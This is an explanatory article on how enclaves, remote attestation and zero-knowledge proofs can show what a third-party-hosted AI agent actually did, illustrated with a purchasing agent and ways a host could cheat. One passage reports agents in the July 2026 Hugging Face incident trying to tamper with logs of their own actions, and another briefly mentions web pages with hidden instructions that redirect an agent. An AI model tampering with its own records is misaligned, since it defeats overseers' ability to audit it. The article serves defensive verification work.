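# Hardware Enclaves and Zero-Knowledge Proofs as Evidence of What an AI Agent Did

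## What there is to verify when an agent acts for someone

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides on steps and calls tools to carry them out. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as a web search or a bank transfer, and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The trace of a run is the ordered record of its model calls, tool calls and results.

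Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, observe that users could in principle host their own agents, but most use a third-party provider because it is convenient and scales. The host is whoever controls the machine the agent runs on, and the verifier is the person or program that relies on the agent's work and wants evidence of it.

A host can read and change the program, the prompts, the tool results and every log the program writes. Grigor and colleagues therefore treat the host as the main adversary, one that may replace models, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, and show only the results that suit it. They assume that it cannot break standard cryptography, and methods for checking a host start from that assumption.

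Most hosts presumably don't want to cheat, but a dishonest host can hand over the same record as an honest one. The verifier can sometimes tell them apart using hardware enclaves, in which a processor signs a report on the program it is running, or zero-knowledge proofs, which let the verifier check a computation mathematically without repeating it.

### A purchasing agent and five ways to cheat

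Suppose a small firm lets an agent buy its office supplies. The agent may spend at most 500 euros on an order, and only with suppliers that the firm has approved. A service company runs the agent on its own servers, so the service company is the host and the firm is the verifier. One order produces this trace:

| Step | Kind | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | The order and the firm's rules | A request for a price search |
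| 2 | Price search | The item wanted | Three offers: 390 euros from a supplier that is not on the list, 420 and 465 euros from approved suppliers |
| 3 | Model call | The order, the rules and the three offers | A request to pay 420 euros |
| 4 | Payment | 420 euros and the supplier's account | A confirmation |

A dishonest host could give the firm exactly the same four entries as an honest host, even after doing any of the following.

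1. It used a cheaper model. The trace names the model that the firm pays for, and the host sent both model calls to a smaller one and kept the difference.
2. It supplied a false price list. The third offer was really 350 euros, and the host changed it to 465 before the model received it, because the supplier at 420 pays the host a commission.
3. It paid 700 euros and recorded 420.
4. It ran the agent ten times and kept one run. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the host repeated the order until the agent picked the supplier with the commission, then deleted the other nine traces.
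5. It left out a second payment. After the 420 euros the agent paid another 200, which took the order over the limit, and the host dropped that entry.

If the agent picks the favoured supplier in only one run out of five, a host that runs it ten times has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, of getting that choice at least once. The host can then keep that run's trace without altering it.

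The switch to a cheaper model is the fraud that researchers have measured best. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper on auditing such switches, gives the example of a provider that bills for Llama-3.1-405B, a large model, but answers with the 70B version or with a heavily quantised copy, whose numbers the provider has rounded to save memory. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this fraud among "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and examined three closely. Of the 24 endpoints they tested (each being one model sold by one service), 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to chosen prompts with the answers that known models give. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82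 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of which model answered, but not as proof, and they do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test in depth. Better fingerprints would not help an auditor whose prompts never reach the substitute model. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes an audit from returned text alone, considers a provider that saves money by swapping the model on only a fraction of requests. If that fraction is 5 per cent, an auditor who sends 20 prompts has about a one in three chance of never encountering the substitute. An auditor who does detect it learns that the provider sometimes swaps models, but not whether it did so on the order the firm is asking about.

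The host also may not know which model answered a request. Many services reach models through a gateway, which puts several vendors behind one address. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that a gateway breaks the link between the model a client requests and the one that answers. A mismatch can result from misconfiguration as easily as from greed.

There is less public evidence of the other frauds. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and allegations that others manipulated their agents' outputs to advertise tokens or authorise salary payouts.

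The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, showed how hard it can be to establish afterwards what agents did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff rebuilt the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI had been testing the agents, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that it did not know they were responsible until about a week later. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, then reviewed some 1,300 transcripts and told Forlini that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The reviewers depended on OpenAI for those transcripts. In August the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, an open specification for hardware-attested records of agent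 activity. Infosecurity Magazine quotes TRACE's developer, OPAQUE, as arguing from this incident that policies and sandbox settings do not prove what a system did. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, so it has a commercial interest in that argument.

### Why the host's own log settles little

The obvious remedy is to make the host keep a log and sign it. Four tools from cryptography are useful for judging how much this helps the firm.

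A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same hash. If the firm holds the hash of a trace and someone later changes 420 to 430 in that trace, the hash of the changed trace will not match the one the firm holds. But anyone can compute a hash, so it does not show where the data came from.

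A digital signature shows that someone who held a particular secret key signed an exact message. The signer computes the signature with the secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues call a signature "a basic kind of proof" in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, which compares enclaves with zero-knowledge proofs.

The verifier still has to know whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a party the verifier already trusts, that a public key belongs to a particular company, website or chip. Web browsers check a certificate whenever they open a secure page.

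With these three tools the firm can verify that a log came from the host and that nobody has changed it since the host signed it. But the host writes the log, so it can pay 700 euros, record 420 and sign the entry, and every check will succeed. It can also write the whole log at the end of the month. Grigor and colleagues similarly argue that older methods of identifying software, in which the platform reports on itself, authenticate the host's claims about its code but don't check the computation.

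A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. To commit to a price list, the host combines the list with a long random number and publishes the hash of the two. The hash reveals nothing useful about the list, and when the host later reveals the list and the number, anyone can check that they match the hash. A host that has to send the firm a commitment after each step cannot rewrite the price search once it knows how the payment turned out, but it can still commit to a false list.

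A signed log can help in a dispute when there is a second record that the host does not control. If the agent pays from the firm's own bank account, the bank statement will show 700 euros, or the second payment, and the host will struggle to explain its signature on the false figure. If the host pays from a pooled account and bills the firm afterwards, the firm has no such record. Either way, it has none for the choice of model, the altered offer or the nine deleted runs.

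### Two kinds of evidence the host cannot simply write

An enclave is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the host. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code and settings loaded into it, called the measurement. The code inside can then have the hardware sign an attestation report, which contains the measurement and a message supplied by the code, such as the hash of a trace. The hardware controls the signing key and the chip's manufacturer certifies it, so the host can deliver the report to the firm but cannot forge one without obtaining a key. The firm therefore has to trust the manufacturer and the chip instead of the host. Russinovich and colleagues list the ways that trust can fail, including faulty design, a compromised supply chain and physical attacks.

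A zero-knowledge proof is a short proof that a computation gave a stated result, and it can hide the private inputs. For a large computation, checking the proof takes far less work than running the computation. In an example from Russinovich and colleagues, the verifier has a hash of a database, a query and an answer. The prover has the database and proves that the database with this hash gives this answer to this query, without revealing any more of its contents. Our host could likewise prove to the firm's insurer that the payments in the trace with a given hash total no more than 500 euros, without revealing the offers or the suppliers' names. The verifier does not have to trust a chip maker, because soundness, a mathematical property of the proof system, makes forgery infeasible. The verifier does still rely on the software that turns the program into equations.

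The insurer's proof can be mathematically valid even if the host made up the trace, because the payments in it still add up to 420 euros. Russinovich and colleagues remark that "argument" or "evidence" might be a more accurate word than "proof" for both technologies.

### Did it run, on what, and was it right?

A firm that asks whether it can trust an order is asking three separate questions: whether the program it agreed to is the one that ran, whether the inputs were true, and whether the action was a good one.

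Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs mainly show whether the agreed program ran. Russinovich and colleagues describe both as starting with a prover and verifier who agree on a program, after which the evidence shows that this program accepted some inputs. If the host substitutes another program, such as one that pays 700 euros but records 420, the enclave's measurement will differ, or the host will be unable to make a proof that the verifier accepts. Substituting a cheaper model can be detected in the same way if the enclave or proof covers the model's own computation. If the model runs on another company's servers, the agreed program can record which model it requested and what text came back, but that record doesn't show whether the company ran the right model.

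It is harder to verify that the inputs were true. In the enclave scheme that Russinovich and colleagues describe, the program reads its private inputs from the untrusted host and can check them only if it has something to check them against. If the price-search service signs its lists, the program can refuse any list without a valid signature, so it would reject the host's change from 350 to 465 euros. For the many services that sign nothing, a web proof can do a similar job by providing a notarised transcript showing that a given website or API sent a given response. Neither method shows that the prices on the website were correct. Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside service behaves as specified, and leave collusion between such a service and the host out of scope.

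Evidence can correctly show that an agent ran the right program on true inputs even when the agent's judgement was poor. The agent can still pay 420 euros for toner that fits none of the firm's printers, without anyone having cheated. A few lines of code can test a rule such as "at most 500 euros, approved suppliers only", so the firm can insist that the agreed program include this test and refuse any payment that fails it. Such a test cannot establish whether the toner was a sensible purchase. The firm also has to read the agreed program closely beforehand, because a proof that hides the details of a run hides them from the firm as well.

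The ten runs and the missing payment do not fit neatly under any of these headings. Each of the ten runs may be a genuine run of the right program on true inputs, and evidence about the one the host kept does not show how many others there were. Grigor and colleagues do not solve this, because their guarantees cover only results that the host eventually delivers. A host can also present an old proof as new. The missing payment is somewhat easier to handle. If the agreed program makes the payments itself and has the hardware sign only the complete trace, the host cannot cut one line out of it. The host can still withhold the whole trace or make the second payment by some other route. To detect either, the firm needs a count that the host does not keep, such as consecutive order numbers from the payment service.

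## How an enclave vouches for the code it runs

An attestation report is useful to the firm only if the firm can trace the report's signature to a chip that the host could not have faked, and its measurement to source code that someone has read. Engineers call this process remote attestation. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), names the parties involved. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier evaluates that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, certifies that the chip can produce genuine evidence. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that the verifier should expect.

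In the purchasing example, the host's server is the attester, the chip maker is the endorser and the firm is the relying party. The firm can leave the appraisal of evidence to an outside service. Under what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the host sends its evidence to the service and shows the firm the result. Under the background-check model, the firm receives the evidence and forwards it to the service. Either way, the firm has to trust the service and its appraisal rules. The example assumes that the firm instead runs the checks on its own computer, which makes it both verifier and relying party.

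### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

AMD's SEV-SNP has the shortest chain from chip to report. It protects a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Each AMD processor has a secret fused into its silicon. The processor combines this secret with the version numbers of its firmware to produce the attestation key, which signs reports, according to *TCB Versioning*, documentation from the confidential-computing vendor enclaive. The vendor's *AMD SEV* explains that the processor can compute the key for its current firmware level or an earlier one, but not a later one, so a host that leaves old, vulnerable firmware in place cannot sign as if it had updated. In AMD's earlier designs, the processor reported its own version number without any cryptography to verify it.

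The firm still has to know that the key belongs to an AMD chip. AMD issues a certificate for each chip at each firmware level. The IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* page describes the chain above that certificate, which runs through an intermediate certificate for the whole product family to AMD's root certificate. The firm gets the root certificate once, from AMD and not from the host, and checks every later report against it.

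The hardware takes the measurement when the enclave starts. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes the steps for TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The host's hypervisor, the software that manages its virtual machines, supplies the new machine's initial memory contents one page at a time. The TDX module, a layer of Intel software between the hypervisor and the enclave, adds each page's address to a running hash, then adds the page's contents in 256-byte blocks, each with its own address. Changing a byte or moving the same bytes to another address changes the final hash. Once the hypervisor closes the measurement, nobody can add to it.

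This launch measurement covers only the virtual firmware, a small program that starts the virtual machine. TDX has four further registers for what loads afterwards. The firmware hashes the operating system's kernel into one of them before starting it, and the software that loads applications can do the same for those. A register starts at zero, and each addition follows the same rule:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ added value)

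Here ‖ joins two strings, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output. Software can add to a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a program cannot remove its own hash once it is recorded there.

The code can now request a report with a message field of up to 64 bytes, and the hardware's signature also covers the firmware versions. AMD's report is 1,184 bytes long, including 64 for the message and 48 for the measurement, according to Debian's *abi.go*, a source file from a library that handles these reports.

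### What the verifier checks

The firm first checks the report's signature with the public half of the attestation key. It then follows the certificates from that key up to its own copy of the vendor's root certificate, and checks that none of them is on the vendor's list of certificates it has withdrawn, for example because a key leaked. Next, it checks that the firmware versions in the report meet its minimum. It also checks that the message field contains what it expects, including a random number it sent beforehand so that the host cannot pass off an old report as a new one. Finally, it checks that the measurement matches a reference value.

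These checks take little time. Russinovich and colleagues give a time of 13 milliseconds on a laptop for checking a compressed AMD report and 27 for one from SGX, Intel's older enclave technology. Keeping the checks current takes more attention. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide for operators describes the revocation lists and firmware data that a verifier needs, which expire 30 days after download. A verifier that refreshes them only when they expire could keep accepting a revoked key for most of a month.

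The firm needs a reference value for the measurement in the report, which is a hash of the compiled program. It can read the agent's source code, but compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files because the compiler has inserted a date or handled the files in another order. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same bytes. The firm, or an auditor it trusts, can then build the program, compute the measurement and compare it with the one in the report. Without a reproducible build, the firm has to trust the publisher's claim that the hash matches the source code.

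With a confidential virtual machine, someone has to rebuild the firmware, kernel and file system as well as the agent. Russinovich and colleagues suggest making the review easier with formally verified code, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, and a code-transparency service, which keeps a public record of released code.

### The purchasing agent in a report

Suppose the service company runs the purchasing agent in a confidential virtual machine. The measurements cover the virtual firmware, the kernel, the libraries and the agent program, including the code that refuses payments above 500 euros or to unapproved suppliers. They should also cover the list of approved suppliers and the name of the model to call. If the program reads these settings or the payment limit from a file that the host supplies after launch, the host can raise the limit to 5,000 euros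 without changing the measurements.

Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields* documents a working system of this kind. The system's measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line, the file systems and the file that lists the containers to run (a container is a packaged program with its libraries). That file must identify each container by its hash. If it gives only a label such as "latest", the measurement covers only the label, and whoever controls the container store can replace the software without changing the measurement.

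The order, the offers, the model's answers and the payment do not exist at launch, so the measurement cannot include them. The report covers them through its message field instead. The agent program keeps the trace in the enclave's memory while it works. After the payment service confirms the 420 euros, the program computes a SHA-384 hash of the firm's random number, the order number and the complete trace joined together, and puts the 48-byte result in the message field. It then requests the report, and the host passes the report and the trace to the firm. The firm computes the same hash from the trace and compares it with the one in the report.

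The signature covers the measurements, the message and the firmware versions. It covers the trace only through the hash, which is enough to expose any later change. This trace is better evidence for the firm than the host's signed log, because the firm has read the program that wrote it, and that program has no code that pays 700 euros and records 420. If the program also opens its own encrypted connection to the price-search service from inside the enclave, the host carries only encrypted traffic and cannot change a price of 350 euros to 465. Russinovich and colleagues mention enclave code that acts as the endpoint of an encrypted connection in this way. The list of certificates the program accepts must then be measured too, or the host could pose as the service.

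The host can still switch the machine off after the payment and before the report. None of these technologies guarantees that the machine will stay available.

### How the Intel, AMD and Nvidia designs differ

SGX isolates part of a single application, whereas TDX and SEV-SNP isolate whole virtual machines. In SGX, the processor protects an enclave's report with a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key inside the processor. Only another enclave on the same machine can check it. Intel therefore supplies a quoting enclave, which checks the authentication code and replaces it with a signature, as *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) describes. Anyone can verify the signed report, which is called a quote.

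TDX works the same way, sending its reports to a quoting enclave that is itself an SGX enclave. Intel therefore requires SGX to be switched on in any server that produces TDX quotes, so a firm that relies on TDX also relies on SGX. The quoting enclave creates its own attestation key. A second Intel enclave checks that the quoting enclave is legitimate and on the same machine, then signs the new public key with a provisioning certification key. The processor derives this provisioning key from its own secrets, and according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the key depends on the machine's firmware level and the identity of the processor package. Intel certifies the provisioning key, which links the chain to Intel's root. According to *Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees* (2022), Intel also lets others write their own quoting enclaves, so a verifier should check which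 one signed the quote.

On AMD chips, a separate core called the AMD Secure Processor builds and signs the report, so AMD needs no quoting enclave. The processor can sign with the key derived from the chip's own secret or with a key that AMD's servers supply and the host loads. Under AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), cloud companies can request certificates for loaded keys.

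Large models run on GPUs, so Nvidia's confidential GPUs matter here. Nvidia publishes few details of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100 GPU. Nvidia burns a device identity key into each GPU. At startup, the GPU combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, and the device identity key signs that key's certificate. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root. It uses its own copy of the root in case the driver that supplied the others can't be trusted, and it checks with an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked. It then compares the 64 measurement records in the GPU's report with signed lists of permitted values.

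| Technology | What it isolates | What signs the report | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application | A quoting enclave | The application code at load |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | An SGX quoting enclave | Virtual firmware at launch, later software in four registers |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | A separate core on the processor | The virtual machine's contents at launch |
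| Nvidia confidential GPU | A region of GPU memory | A security processor on the GPU | The GPU's firmware and configuration |

### Why the GPU depends on the virtual machine beside it

Gu and colleagues state that Nvidia's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine. The GPU receives its work from a driver, and at startup the driver and GPU set up secret keys to encrypt the data that passes between them. If the host ran the driver, the host would hold those keys. The GPU would still be genuine and its report valid, but the host, which the firm is trying to guard against, could read the data. When the driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine, the host forwards data that it cannot read.

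The GPU's measurements also don't show which model is running, the fact that matters most to the firm, because they cover only firmware and configuration. That evidence has to come from the program in the virtual machine that loads the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) into the GPU. The program can hash the weights before loading them and refuse any whose hash does not match a value in its own measured code. The firm can then infer from the virtual machine's measurement that the large model ran, not the cheaper one.

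A compromised virtual machine breaks this inference because it has full control over the GPU's configuration and has access to all data before the GPU does. Gu and colleagues conclude that any such compromise also undermines the GPU's protection. The virtual machine may also be the only party that checks the GPU's report, in which case the firm relies on the measured code to have checked it. Alternatively, the firm checks both reports itself, as in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a study of Nvidia's newer generation.

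When the firm checks both attestations, it needs a link between them, since the host could otherwise attach a report from a GPU elsewhere. Secret Network links the two by putting the random number from the GPU's attestation into the virtual machine's message field. Birkholz and colleagues call this kind of machine a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and passes it on.

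All the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the evidence to hold make up the trusted computing base. For a purchasing agent on TDX whose model runs on an Nvidia GPU, it includes:

- Intel's processor, with its TDX module and quoting enclave;
- the GPU and its firmware;
- the virtual machine's own firmware, its kernel and Nvidia's driver;
- the agent program and its libraries;
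- the software with which the firm checks the reports.

Chip makers often use "trusted computing base" (TCB) more narrowly, to mean the firmware components that have version numbers. In their documents, an "up-to-date TCB" means only that those components are the current versions.

Outsiders cannot fully inspect Nvidia's part. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host with the GPU in confidential mode, 1,042 fields, about 0.02 per cent of the space, still returned non-zero values. Nvidia has not documented what most registers do, and the researchers ask it to explain why these fields remain exposed.

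### Five premises behind a valid report

Suppose every check succeeds and the firm wants to conclude that the agent it approved paid 420 euros. It needs five premises:

1. The attestation key exists only in genuine hardware.
2. The measurement in the report is that of the code loaded.
3. Isolation held from launch to output.
4. The attested code does what its reader thinks.
5. The vendor issues and revokes certificates honestly.

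A valid signature shows that the signer of these bytes held the attestation key. The vendor certifies only genuine chips and withdraws leaked keys (premise 5), and nobody has a copy of the key outside such a chip (premise 1), so a genuine chip made the signature. That chip had loaded the code with this measurement (premise 2). The host did not interfere with the code while it ran, so the code chose the message (premise 3). The code puts a hash in the message field only after recording every payment correctly (premise 4), so the firm can believe the trace.

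**Premise 1, the key.** Anyone who obtains an attestation key can sign any statement without an enclave. The attacker copies the approved measurement, which is usually public, invents a trace, and computes its hash. Every check succeeds because the key and its certificates are real, so the firm would believe that an isolated agent had bought toner for 420 euros when there may have been no agent. One stolen key can sign any number of forged reports about any program until the vendor revokes it. On an AMD chip, a thief with the fused secret could compute the key for every firmware level, so updating the firmware would not help.

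A chip's attestation key can leak before the chip reaches a server. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can forge evidence if they compromise the factory process that installs the keys. If the manufacturer generates a key outside the chip, the key exists there unencrypted, perhaps protected only by physical security. If the chip generates its own key, someone still has to deliver the public half securely to the certifying authority, or an attacker could get their own key certified.

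Intel's registration service for servers checks that a platform is genuine, then stores its root keys and derives the public halves of the provisioning keys from them. Anyone with the root keys can normally derive the secret halves too, so a thief with access to that database could presumably forge quotes for those machines. Certificates issued this way have a CachedKeys field set to "true", which a verifier can check. AMD's loaded keys also need protection in transit, because they come from outside the chip.

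**Premise 2, the measurement.** If a flaw lets the host swap a page of memory after the hardware has hashed it, a genuine chip will sign the approved measurement for a program that pays 700 euros and records 420, and the firm will trust the wrong program. A verifier can also trust the wrong program when the hardware has no flaw. Under TDX, the launch measurement covers only the virtual firmware, so a verifier that checks this value and ignores the four runtime measurement registers will accept any kernel and any agent.

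**Premise 3, isolation.** The measurement is taken at launch and doesn't reflect later changes to the enclave's memory. If the host can write to that memory during the run, it can change the third offer from 350 euros to 465 before the model reads it, and the report will be identical to an honest one. A host that can only read the memory may still be able to copy the secret key for the enclave's encrypted connections and answer in the enclave's place. Gu and colleagues cite a long list of published security flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, many of which need firmware updates to fix.

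Isolation can also fail by accident. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of an undetected bit flip in memory caused by a cosmic ray. The enclave then signs a wrong result, whereas the same error in a program generating a zero-knowledge proof would make the proof fail verification.

Premise 4, about the code, can fail because the firm misread the program or the program has a bug. For example, if the spending test checks each payment against a 500-euro limit but never adds the payments up, the agent can pay 420 euros and then another 200 on the same order, with a valid report for every step. This error is the firm's own, and better hardware would not have prevented it.

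This premise is harder to satisfy for an agent than for a fixed calculation. Measured code can download a new tool, run a script that the model just wrote, or feed the model a web page with hidden instructions to change supplier. The launch measurement stays the same in all three cases, and the agent may behave in ways that nobody foresaw from the source. A well-designed program can record each new tool in one of TDX's registers before starting it, so that the firm can see which ones ran. The source doesn't show what the model will ask for, so the firm has to rely on the checks around the model, such as the spending limit, to control the model's own choices.

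**Premise 5, the vendor.** The firm's checks all depend on a certificate that the vendor signed. If the vendor certifies a key that is in no chip, by mistake or under government pressure, or a thief does so with the vendor's signing key, the firm will accept forged reports just as if a genuine key had leaked. If the vendor learns of a leak and delays the revocation, the firm will go on trusting a key that others hold. If the vendor still lists a vulnerable firmware version as acceptable, the firm may believe that an unsafe machine is safe. The firm cannot detect any of these failures from the report.

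A verifier can reduce its risk by trusting fewer machines. Birkholz and colleagues describe one that stores the keys of particular devices instead of accepting every device the manufacturer certifies. They add that this restriction often matters because someone with physical possession of a device has more ways to attack it.

### The report as a proof

Russinovich and colleagues treat an attestation report as a proof in its own right, which they call a confidential-computing proof. The agreed program reads the statement to prove from its initial memory and the private inputs from the host. It then checks whether the inputs satisfy the statement and requests a report only if they do.

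The insurer from the purchasing example could accept such a proof instead of a zero-knowledge proof, with the trace as the private input. The program hashes the trace, checks the result against the hash in the statement, adds up the payments and requests its report if the total is within the limit. The insurer learns nothing else about the trace, because the hardware measured the program before the program read the trace.

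The insurer makes three checks:

- the report is valid and comes from a hardware platform that it trusts;
- the program tests the statement correctly and matches the code measurement;
- the measurement of initial memory contains the right statement, in this case the right hash and the limit of 500 euros.

Checking that the report is valid involves checking the signature, certificates, revocation and firmware, and the result is reliable only if the assumptions about the key and the vendor hold. The two comparisons with the measurement assume that the hardware measured what it loaded. The insurer reviews the program to check that the code does what the insurer thinks it does.

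An agent does not quite fit this construction. The insurer's program tests a statement fixed before it starts, while the purchasing agent communicates with outside services and produces a trace that nobody knows at launch. The agent's result has to go in the message field, and the firm needs a further check that the message matches the trace. Russinovich and colleagues allow for such programs, since an enclave can serve many requests, return a report for each, and open connections to other parties, but the verifier then has more code to trust.

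None of the three checks tests whether isolation held. Russinovich and colleagues say the proofs are sound if the hardware is trustworthy, and they suggest ways to make that more likely. A verifier can refuse reports from processors that lack critical firmware updates, or accept only processors it knows are in a data centre it trusts. The enclave's program can also repeat parts of its work to catch errors. A host that has found a new way into the enclave's memory may well meet all of these conditions.

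## Tying an attestation to the right machine, session and moment

A report can satisfy all five premises of the last section and still mislead the firm, because a genuine report may come from an earlier time, another connection or another machine. Suppose the firm orders the same toner every month, and the agent's program puts only a hash of the trace in the message field. In October the host can skip the order, resubmit September's trace and report, and bill the firm again. Security engineers call this a replay, and every signature and measurement in the resubmitted report will be correct.

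### Nonces

The random number that the firm sends beforehand, called a nonce, prevents replays if the firm never reuses a nonce and the host cannot predict it. Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes a flaw in Keylime, software that checks servers through a separate security chip. Keylime's verifier sent the same number every time, so an attacker with full control of a server could collect valid reports and present them later.

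Without a nonce, a brief break-in can also have lasting effects. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp inside enclaves. The company's review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists the lack of freshness in attestation reports among eight high-severity issues. According to its later *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who compromised one session could have reused that session's attestation report indefinitely, from a fake server anywhere in the world. Meta fixed this by putting a random number from the client's connection into every report.

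A nonce shows that the report was made after the firm sent the nonce, but it doesn't always show when the agent did the work. If the firm sends the nonce with the order and the program ties the two together from the start, the run must have begun after the nonce was sent. If the firm sends the nonce only when it asks for evidence, the program may be signing a trace it stored weeks ago.

### Attested TLS

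The firm also needs to know who is at the other end of its connection before it sends anything secret, such as the login for the bank account from which the agent pays. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, opens with an exchange called the handshake:

1. The client sends a random number and the value gˣ, where g is public and x is a secret number that the client has just chosen.
2. The server replies with gʸ, where y is its own secret. Both sides can now compute gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot, and they derive encryption keys from it and from the messages so far.
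3. The server sends a certificate containing its public key, and signs the handshake messages with the matching private key.

In attested TLS, an attestation report vouches for the server's public key, as a certificate authority does on the web. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), an early design for SGX, put the attestation information in the certificate so that the TLS software needed little change.

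Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data, worked in a similar way. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how its client sends a 64-byte nonce and the enclave generates a new key pair for the connection. The enclave then requests a report with this message:

message = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce)

The enclave places the report in its certificate. The client recomputes the hash, checks the report and compares the measurements with its policy.

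### Relay and diversion

Even after a client verifies that a report came from a genuine enclave, an attacker may hold the other end of the connection. In a relay attack, the attacker forwards the client's challenge to a genuine enclave, returns the enclave's report and keeps the client's connection for itself. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to another machine that it has compromised. The host is well placed to do either because it carries the enclave's traffic.

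Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led the main study of these attacks. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, work accepted at the security conference ESORICS, analysed designs that send the report during the handshake. They tested seven choices for the message field:

| | What the enclave puts in the message field | Where designers used it |
|---|---|---|
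| 1 | The random number in the client's TLS handshake | Meta's earlier design |
| 2 | A separate nonce that the client sends for attestation | |
| 3 | An "early exporter", a value computed from the client's first message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
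| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | An IETF draft |

They wrote the security goal as a formula:

∀ ev, x, y: Client(ev, x) ∧ Server(ev, y) → x = y

In words, if the client accepts evidence *ev* on a connection with secret x, and the enclave issued that evidence on a connection with secret y, then x and y must be equal. (Here x and y are whole session secrets, not the exponents above.) The goal has three levels. Level 1 concerns the shared value gˣʸ, level 2 the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and level 3 the key that encrypts the client's application data, which would include the bank login. A design that reaches one level also reaches those below it.

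The researchers checked the designs with ProVerif, a tool that treats the cryptography as unbreakable and searches for attacks by someone who controls the network. They found relay attacks on all seven. Miladinovic and colleagues accept that none of the existing products, including their own, reached even level 1.

### What the attacker must already hold

When the message contains only the client's random number, an attacker can relay a report without knowing any secret. The attacker opens its own connection to a genuine enclave, sends the client's number, and passes the resulting report back to the client. Meta's fix for replay therefore left relay possible, although Trail of Bits had described the fix as tying each report to a specific connection.

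When the message contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the enclave's private TLS key for that connection to sign the handshake in step 3. This key is separate from the attestation key. The program inside the virtual machine usually generates it, and the hardware signs whatever message the program supplies without checking who else holds the private key. An attacker might read the key from the enclave's memory, or get it through a bug in the program or from another party that supplied it to the enclave. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, add the case of a key made from poor random numbers. They point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, where an instruction could return insufficiently random values and still signal success, but they do not claim that the flaw has broken any attested TLS product.

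The public catalogue of software flaws lists a relay attack on Cocos AI as CVE-2026-33697. Its record, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. The attacker first has to extract the private TLS key through physical access, a side channel or a transient-execution attack, which exploits work that a processor starts and then discards. No patch existed when the record appeared in March 2026. One assessor scored the flaw 7.5 out of 10 (High), and another rated it Medium. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) links this CVE to Meta and Contrast, but the record lists only Cocos AI.

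How much the attack adds is debatable, because an attacker who can read the enclave's memory at will can probably take the bank login from there, with little need to relay anything. Miladinovic and colleagues note that their enclave makes a new key for every connection, which leaves a thief little time to use a stolen key, and that the hardware's isolation remains the main defence. They also concede that a design should not "stake everything on a single assumption". *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for vouching for individual machines, argues that a report containing the server's certificate resists relay unless a key leaks, and assumes that such a leak requires a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues reject that assumption because bugs and bad random numbers can also expose a key.

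They also compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for several hardware attacks, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But an attacker may need one of those hardware attacks to get the TLS key, which makes the comparison less informative.

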